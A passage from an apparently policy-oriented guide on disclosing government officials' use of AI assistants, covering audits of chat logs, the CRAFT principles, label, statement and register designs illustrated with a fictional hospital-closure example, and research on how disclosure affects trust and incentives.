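An auditor could read a random sample of the conversations instead of all of them. Suppose a minister's office has 5,000 conversations a year, and in 2% of them the assistant in effect made a decision. If the auditor read 200 chosen at random, she would have a 98% chance of finding at least one of these. Her chance of finding one particular conversation would be only 4%, so she should also ask for every conversation about the year's most important decisions.

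The public would have to trust the auditor, and a government could appoint one who was unlikely to challenge it. Inspection would work best alongside ordinary records requests, with the auditor reading conversations that the public can't see yet. Neither delayed release nor inspection helps if the official used the chatbot while logged out. Offices would need to require staff and office-holders to do official work in accounts that the office controls, and would need to stop users from deleting chats in those accounts.

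## What should officials disclose, and what does disclosure achieve?

An official should disclose what an AI assistant contributed to a decision, how somebody checked it, and who is responsible for the result. The public learns very little from being told only that she used AI. In most experiments, people trust a writer less once they learn that AI was involved, and they rarely suspect AI use when the writer doesn't mention it. Voluntary rules therefore give officials a reason not to disclose, but if everything had to carry a label, readers would soon learn nothing from it.

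### The CRAFT principles

A disclosure is much shorter than a full chat log, so somebody has to choose what goes into it. The CRAFT principles, which Fourie and colleagues published in July 2026 for people who make policy, offer a way to choose. The name stands for five principles:

- **Control:** people and institutions stay in charge of the work and the tools, and can still do the work without the model.
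- **Rigour:** they treat the model's output as unverified until they have checked it.
- **Accountability:** the office names somebody to answer for the work, who may not shift the blame to the model.
- **Fairness:** groups and ideas that the model under-represents still get fair representation in the policy.
- **Transparency:** the office discloses where and how it used the model, more fully as the model's role "moves from expression to substance".

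Fourie and colleagues argue that using a model without disclosing it is not plagiarism, because plagiarism means taking another person's work and a model is not a person. Disclosure matters because people need to understand how a policy came about before they can accept it as legitimate. An official can therefore say little about an assistant that corrects commas, since it hardly affects that process, but should say more about one that ranks the options, since it affects the process a great deal.

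They add that transparency supports legitimacy only where an office has already applied the other four principles. This seems right, because a minister who admits that nobody checked a summary is being honest but has not improved the summary.

The guide ends by disclosing that a language model helped to collect and synthesise sources, criticised parts of the text, drafted the table of principles and helped with the final edit, and that the human authors verified the facts. That is more than most officials reveal, but the disclosure does not name the model or its version. If somebody later found a fault in a particular model, readers could not tell whether it had affected the guide.

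### One hospital closure, disclosed three ways

Suppose the health minister from the earlier examples closes the rural hospital. Her office used a fictional assistant, Ministry Assistant 4.1, to correct the grammar of a letter to residents, look up the drive to the next emergency department, summarise 1,200 consultation responses, and rank the options. Staff found mistakes in the last three tasks. The minister then read the papers and decided herself to close the hospital.

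One design puts a label on every text that AI helped to produce, as the Inter-Parliamentary Union recommends. Suvanto and colleagues also quote British government guidance that told staff to "clearly signpost" AI-generated content. A fairly generous label might read:

> AI-assisted (Ministry Assistant 4.1): drafting and research. Checked by staff. Responsible: Joan Pritchard, director of hospital planning.

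This label takes seconds to add. But it would be the same on the letter and the decision paper, so a resident could not tell that the assistant had fixed commas in the letter and ranked the hospital's options in the decision paper. Staff can evade the rule by leaving the label off, or protect themselves by putting it on everything, which makes it useless to readers.

Another design requires a statement only above a threshold. Following Fourie and colleagues, the threshold could come just after language correction, so the letter would need no statement. To spare staff from reporting every trivial question, the rule could cover only material that reached the decision papers. The closure paper would then carry this:

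> We used Ministry Assistant 4.1 to prepare this decision. It summarised 1,200 consultation responses. Staff compared the summary with 100 of them and added concerns about farm accidents that the summary had left out. The assistant gave the drive to the next emergency department as 35 minutes, but we used the ambulance service's winter figure of 55. The assistant proposed four options and ranked closure first. Staff added a fifth, visiting surgeons. Joan Pritchard, director of hospital planning, is responsible for these checks. The minister considered all five options and is responsible for the decision.

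A resident who reads this statement knows to ask why nobody compared the other 1,100 responses with the summary, and why the option of visiting surgeons came late. The statement might take half an hour to write, and opponents would certainly quote the 35 minutes. An office could evade the rule by calling the ranking "editing", or by having an adviser retype the options as his own.

The last design is a register, which the office keeps and auditors can inspect. Each task gets an entry. This one is for the list of options:

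| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Date and user | 4 March, adviser in the minister's office |
| Tool | Ministry Assistant 4.1, system prompt of 12 February |
| Task | Propose options for the site and rank them |
| Prompt and answer | Stored in full |
| Use in the decision | First draft of the options section |
| Checks | Planning staff reviewed the list and added visiting surgeons; nobody repeated the prompt |
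| Responsible | Joan Pritchard for the checks, the minister for the decision |

An auditor who opened the stored prompt might find that the adviser had begun with "We need to close this hospital", which would cast doubt on the ranking. Neither published text would reveal that. But the public learns nothing from a register until an auditor reports on it. If an office had 5,000 conversations a year and staff spent two minutes on each entry, the register would take one person about 167 hours, or four weeks. Software could fill in most of the fields, but it would miss anything the adviser asked on his own phone, which is the obvious way around a register.

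### What admitting AI use does to trust

Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona ran 13 experiments with more than 5,000 people. In every one, people trusted somebody less after that person disclosed using AI. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025), an article from their university, reports, for example, that disclosure reduced students' trust in a professor who graded with AI by 16%, investors' trust in a firm that used it in advertising by 18%, and clients' trust in a graphic designer who used it by 20%. Softer wording, such as saying that AI had only proofread the text or that a person had reviewed it, did not prevent the fall. Trust fell further when somebody else exposed the AI use.

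In a smaller follow-up, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, Schilke and Reimann tried to explain the effect. They asked 94 people to imagine working in a warehouse whose managing director had just dismissed a colleague by letter. Half saw that he had drafted it with ChatGPT, and the others saw only a loading symbol. Average trust in him was 2.38 in the first group and 2.81 in the second, a gap of 0.46 standard deviations. People who knew about ChatGPT found his methods less typical, and seemed to conclude from this that he was less committed and less authentic. A dismissal letter is a harsh test, since most people would expect a manager to write one himself.

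The experiment closest to government text used posts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main US public health agency. In *The Disclosure Dilemma*, Long, Oyewole and colleagues showed 1,500 Americans four real posts on subjects such as strep throat and hearing loss. As far as the researchers knew, people had written them all, but some participants saw a label saying that AI had generated or edited them. The label lowered the posts' credibility by 0.18 points on a seven-point scale and did little or no harm to trust in the CDC. Another group read the posts without a label and was then told that, according to news reports, the CDC had used AI for posts like these and decided not to disclose it. This group trusted the CDC half a point less than people who had seen a label from the start.

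Long and colleagues also report that people who saw the label learned 17% less from the posts. That figure appears to be a drop in the odds of a correct answer. Participants got 79% of the questions right on average, so the drop amounts to only about three percentage points.

In this experiment, the label "edited by AI" did no better than "generated by AI". Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins likewise found a penalty both for text that AI wrote and for text it only helped to write. But Long and colleagues describe earlier work by Altay and Gilardi in which the penalty disappeared when people read an explanation of how little the AI had done. Without that explanation, most people assumed the AI had done everything. An official who used an assistant lightly may therefore need several sentences of explanation to avoid the penalty. However, more detail may not always help. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*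 (2026), a study of 40 news readers, compared no disclosure, one line and a detailed account, and found a trade-off between readers' wish for transparency and their trust in the news.

*Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025) reports an experiment with 261 people in which disclosing AI use lowered opinions of the writer most for emotional and personal texts. That may be why Downing Street was so keen to deny that ChatGPT had added feeling to Burnham's speech. Participants who knew more about AI were more tolerant, but Schilke and Reimann found that even frequent AI users trusted people less when those people disclosed using it. So it is unclear whether this loss of trust will fade as people get used to AI.

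### Do voters punish politicians for it?

Many Americans say they would think less of a candidate who used AI for writing. In Pew Research Center's *From political speeches to songs* (2025), 71% said they would like a candidate less if they knew AI had helped write the candidate's speech. Verasight's *How Americans want AI handled in politics and public life* (2026) found that 45% would be less likely to support a candidate whose campaign had used AI to write its materials, while 44% said it would make no difference. In the same poll, 74% wanted campaigns to always disclose AI-written messages.

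Verasight asked how people would react if they "discovered" AI use, and Pew Research Center asked about learning of it after the fact. Both questions are closer to exposure than to a candidate's own admission, so neither poll quite measures how much disclosure would hurt a candidate.

People may also act differently from how they predict they will. *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024) describes an experiment with about 4,450 Democrats, Republicans and independents, some of whom read about a candidate's deceptive use of AI. Partisans disapproved of such use by their own party's candidate but did not rate the party lower, and independents did not rate either party lower. If voters forgive their own side for deception, they will probably forgive a minister for an undisclosed AI summary. She would then have less to fear from exposure, and so less reason to disclose.

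A label can do harm by raising unwarranted suspicion. Campaigns & Elections' *AI Disclaimers on Campaign Ads Are Sowing Mistrust, Study Finds* describes a test of a mock advertisement for a mayoral candidate. Approval fell sharply when an AI disclaimer appeared, even on a version with no AI content. The political consultants' trade body ran the study, and its members would rather not carry disclaimers, but the result agrees with the CDC experiment. Many viewers missed the disclaimer in small type, so a campaign could obey the law and still hide its use of AI.

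Labels also do little to protect readers from a slanted argument. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) gave 1,601 Americans AI-written messages about policies such as drug imports and pay for college athletes. Some participants were told that an AI model had written the message, some that a human expert had, and some nothing about who wrote it. The AI label did not make the messages less persuasive. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), a representative sample of British adults thought labelled text was less accurate and were less interested in the policy it described, but the label did not reduce their support for the policy. Disclosure is better justified as a way to show the public, a committee or a journalist where to look for mistakes.

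### Why silence pays

An official who doesn't disclose using AI usually loses nothing, because most readers don't think about AI unless somebody mentions it. In *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, Zhu and Molnar (2025) showed 647 Americans an email from someone called Alex, such as a job application or a thank-you note. ChatGPT wrote every version, with minor edits by the researchers. The table shows the average impression of Alex, where 0 is the average of all ratings.

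| What participants learned about the email | Impression of Alex |
|---|---|
| Alex wrote it without AI | 0.39 |
| Nothing | 0.43 |
| Either Alex or AI may have written it | 0.13 |
| AI wrote all of it | −0.94 |

Participants who were told nothing about how the email was written liked Alex as much as those who believed he had written every word. Among people who were reminded about AI, ratings fell by only 0.26, about a fifth of the full drop of 1.33, as if they saw a one-in-five chance that AI had written the email. Yet 46% of the participants had used AI for their own messages in the previous two weeks. The data come from November 2024, but a later University of Michigan article on two experiments with more than 1,300 people reports the same pattern.

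An official's silence about using AI does not reveal whether they used it, because readers don't notice the silence, and a minister who wrote her own speech has no easy way to prove it. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) summarises an argument by the economists Grossman and Milgrom that silence is revealing when sellers can prove the quality of their goods. Sellers of the best goods provide proof, so buyers think worse of the rest. The next best then have a reason to provide it too, and in the end buyers assume the worst of anyone who stays silent.

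An official who cared only about her reputation would therefore disclose only if:

chance of exposure × cost of exposure > cost of disclosure

If an official would lose three times as much trust from exposure as from disclosing her AI use, she would stay silent unless the chance of exposure was above one in three. If the chance was 5%, she would disclose only if she would lose more than 20 times as much trust from exposure. Many officials would disclose anyway because they think it right, but under a voluntary rule they would lose more trust than colleagues who stay silent and are not exposed.

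The British ministerial statements and Swedish motions contained no declarations of AI use. Scientists rarely disclose it either, even where journals have rules. *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025) found that 70% of 5,114 journals had an AI policy, and most of these policies required disclosure. But only 76 of 75,000 papers published since 2023 disclosed any use, and AI writing had grown as fast in journals with a policy as in those without one.

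### Making everyone disclose

A disclosure rule that binds every office can make officials more willing to disclose. Audits make undisclosed use more likely to be discovered, and sanctions make discovery worse for the official. Disclosure may also damage trust less, since the loss of trust seems to begin with the impression that using AI is unusual, and a statement that every minister has to make is routine. Nobody appears to have tested this last effect in a government. Schilke and Reimann recommend strong enforcement of any mandate, because otherwise only the people who comply suffer the loss of trust.

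The sanctions for failing to disclose AI use should not be too severe. *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (2026), an economic model of an online platform that requires creators to disclose AI use, finds that a moderate penalty is sometimes best because a harsh one also drives away valuable AI-assisted work. A ministry, unlike a platform, does not seek profit, but staff who feared for their jobs might similarly stop using a helpful tool, or use it on a private phone instead.

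The main objection to a universal rule is that people will comply without disclosing anything useful. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) examined two AI conferences that had disclosure policies but did not enforce them strictly. Disclosures appeared in 64% of the papers submitted to one and 40% of those in the other, far more than He and Bu found in journals, perhaps because AI researchers are less embarrassed about using AI. But most disclosures were a sentence or two long, and 95 submissions to one conference contained the same statement, word for word. That statement included all the details readers expect, but it can hardly have described 95 different projects accurately.

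Labels also become less useful as AI use spreads. If offices use AI for 13% of documents, labels pick out a minority for closer reading, but at 95% readers could guess that AI was used without a label. The fixed announcement in the New York bill on speeches has the same weakness.

Rules should probably drop the label for language correction, require the fuller statement above the threshold, and have the statements recorded in a register. The hospital statement would be hard to reuse because it reports a wrong journey time and a missing option specific to that decision. A rule could require this kind of detail, such as what staff corrected and which source they used. Someone could still invent a check, so auditors should ask for the evidence behind a random sample of statements. To find offices that disclose too little, auditors could compare the number of statements from each office with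 a detector's estimate of its overall AI use.

Keeping a register would be too much work for a legislator with two aides, but she could write a short statement on the bills she introduces. A ministry that closes hospitals can do both. The rule should give people a few weeks to correct an omission without punishment. Otherwise, an official who learns that her adviser used an assistant without telling her has a reason to keep quiet too.
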